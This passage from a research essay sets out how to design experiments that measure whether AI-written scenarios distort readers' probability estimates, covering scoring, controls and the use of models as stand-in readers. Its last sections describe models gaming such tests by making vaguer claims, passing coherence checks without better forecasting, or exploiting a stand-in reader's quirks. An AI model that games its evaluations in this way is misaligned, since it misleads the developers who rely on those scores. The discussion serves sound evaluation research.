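A percentage is itself information, so some of the list's readers should see the same percentage as the scenario's readers. If only the scenario's readers saw the model's 5%, their estimates might fall below those of the list's readers, and the scenario would look harmless. Suppose the percentage lowers the estimates of the scenario's readers from 16% to 9% and those of the list's readers from 8% to 6%. The vividness effect, measured as the difference in log odds, then shrinks from 0.78 to 0.44, so the percentage removes a little under half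 of it.

Some of the scenarios should describe likely events, such as a European recession within ten years. Otherwise, a signal that made people lower every estimate would score very well.

Conversations are harder to compare because each user reads a different text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) had 171 people talk to a model for up to ten turns, some on control topics and others about a claim that the model argued for. Beliefs changed more when the model was arguing. The control conversations account for the effect of talking to a model, but not for the effect of the facts that come up.

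One solution is to put people in groups of three. The first person develops the canal story with a chatbot for eight turns, the second reads the transcript, and the third reads a plain list of everything in it. The difference between the second and third people's probability estimates would come from the storytelling, and the difference between the first and second people's estimates would come from taking part.

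### Futures that resolve too late

Nobody can score a forecast about 2029 in 2027, so most of the 100 questions should have earlier deadlines. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses AI agents to write such questions, and one of its prompts sets an eleven-week window for resolution. The prompt also specifies events with a probability between 5% and 95%. An experiment on scenarios would have to drop that condition, because many of the events people ask about are less likely than 5%.

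Researchers could also use past events that few people followed, such as a vote in a small country's parliament, and exclude readers who already knew the result. The model writing the scenario mustn't have access to the result either, or the scenario might give it away.

For distant events, forecasts can be scored against a better-informed forecast instead of the outcome. Until a market question resolves, *ForecastBench* (2024) scores forecasts by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast on the previous day. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes paying forecasters according to how close their forecasts are to the forecast of someone with more information.

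Another method, reciprocal scoring, rewards one group for matching another group's forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which this produced forecasts almost as accurate as those produced by rewards based on real outcomes. The reference forecasts must come from people who haven't read the scenario. Otherwise, it could distort both groups' forecasts in the same way, and its readers would still score well.

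Researchers also have to avoid scoring only the questions that settle early. Suppose that 100 events each have a 5% chance of happening within three years. After one year, perhaps two have happened, and the other 98 questions are still open because their deadlines haven't passed. If researchers score only the two settled questions, readers who said 16% score better than readers who said 5%, the correct probability.

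*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a time-weighted version of the Brier score has a related flaw, since it rewards people for overstating the chance of events that might happen soon. The remedy is to wait until a fixed date to score anything, and then count every event that hasn't happened by its deadline as a "no".

### Disputed reference probabilities

Experts may not agree that the chance of a closure is 5%, but the vividness effect of 0.78 doesn't depend on that figure, because it compares two groups of readers. The conclusion that the scenario made people less accurate requires only a rough estimate of the true chance. It holds whenever that chance is below 12%, which is halfway between the two groups' estimates. If experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 10%, the conclusion would hold for all of them.

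For some questions the range is much wider. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when general AI will arrive. If a panel's estimates ran from 5% to 40%, the experiment could measure how far a story shifted readers' estimates, but not whether it made them more accurate.

Researchers can still find some errors in such cases by checking whether people's probability estimates are consistent with one another. They could define three futures that exclude one another and cover every possibility, write a scenario for each, and have separate groups each read one scenario and estimate the probability of that future. Support theory predicts that the three average estimates will add up to more than 100%, which would be an error whichever expert was right. Comparing this total with the total from groups who read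 lists instead would show how much of the excess came from the storytelling.

### Readers who report plausibility

A reader who answers "16%" when asked for a probability may mean only that the story made sense, in which case the experiment has measured plausibility instead. To reduce this risk, researchers can ask for both, with the plausibility rating first, so that readers can record that the story is coherent before they estimate its probability. They can also ask for a count, such as how many of 1,000 possible futures include a closure for any reason.

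Bets are a stricter test. A reader could choose between winning a prize if the canal closes and winning the same prize if a computer draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. Someone who chooses the canal when 5 of the balls are red, but the bag when 10 are red, has put the chance of closure between 5% and 10% without having to name a probability. This works best for questions with near deadlines, since few people care about a prize they would receive in 2029.

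Some people also write 50% when they mean they have no idea. If a tenth of a group did this and everyone else said 5%, the average would be 9.5%. Reporting the median and the full spread of answers alongside the average would make this visible.

### Models as stand-in readers

Testing every draft on hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so developers will want to use models as readers, but the evidence so far suggests caution. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 British people who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models' stated positions changed more often than people's did, but by less, and the models failed to identify which comments people found convincing. When the researchers supplied people's real starting positions, five of the six models showed no overall directional bias, though they still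 made errors about individuals.

Models also tend to attach higher probabilities to hedging words than people do, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Asking models to explain their answers made the answers more consistent but didn't remove the difference. In research that Jhang cites, GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule far less often than people did, so a model's answers might not reveal that a story misleads people.

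Random variation is also a problem. When Lu and Zhang ran the same small model twice on the same material, its forecasts differed by an average of six percentage points. A single run of a model like that couldn't detect the plain list's hypothetical error of three points.

Before relying on a stand-in, researchers should check that its estimates differ between list and scenario as much as people's do. A model that gave 8% after the list and 9% after the scenario would match people on the list but miss nearly all of the vividness effect. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between models' reactions to arguments and changes of mind that people themselves confirmed. Developers would have to repeat the check with new texts, because a model trained to score well with a stand-in reader could produce texts that exploit the stand-in's peculiarities.

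### Text written to pass the test

If readers' accuracy were the only goal, the ideal reply to a request for a canal scenario might contain no scenario, only a forecast that leaves readers well calibrated, such as "The canal will probably stay open; the chance of a closure is about 5%." Training could push models toward such replies. Band and colleagues noticed that their model made more imprecise claims, which are easier to get right. For example, after declining to identify a term from chemistry with confidence, it wrote that it was sure such a term existed.

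Paleka and colleagues warn that models could learn to pass coherence checks without forecasting any better. Changing the checks regularly and scoring forecasts against real outcomes as they become known would make this harder.

A test of scenarios therefore needs a second score for usefulness. Other readers could judge whether the text answers the request, and a short quiz could show whether people understood how a drought might lead to a closure. Researchers could also ask planners what a shipping company should prepare for, and have experts rate the answers without knowing which text each planner had read. Among texts that were about equally useful, a developer would then prefer the one that left readers best calibrated.

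The test should also include related questions that the stated percentage doesn't answer, such as whether the canal authority will cut daily crossings before 2028. Readers who understood the scenario and its uncertainties should do better on these questions than readers who only copied the 5%.
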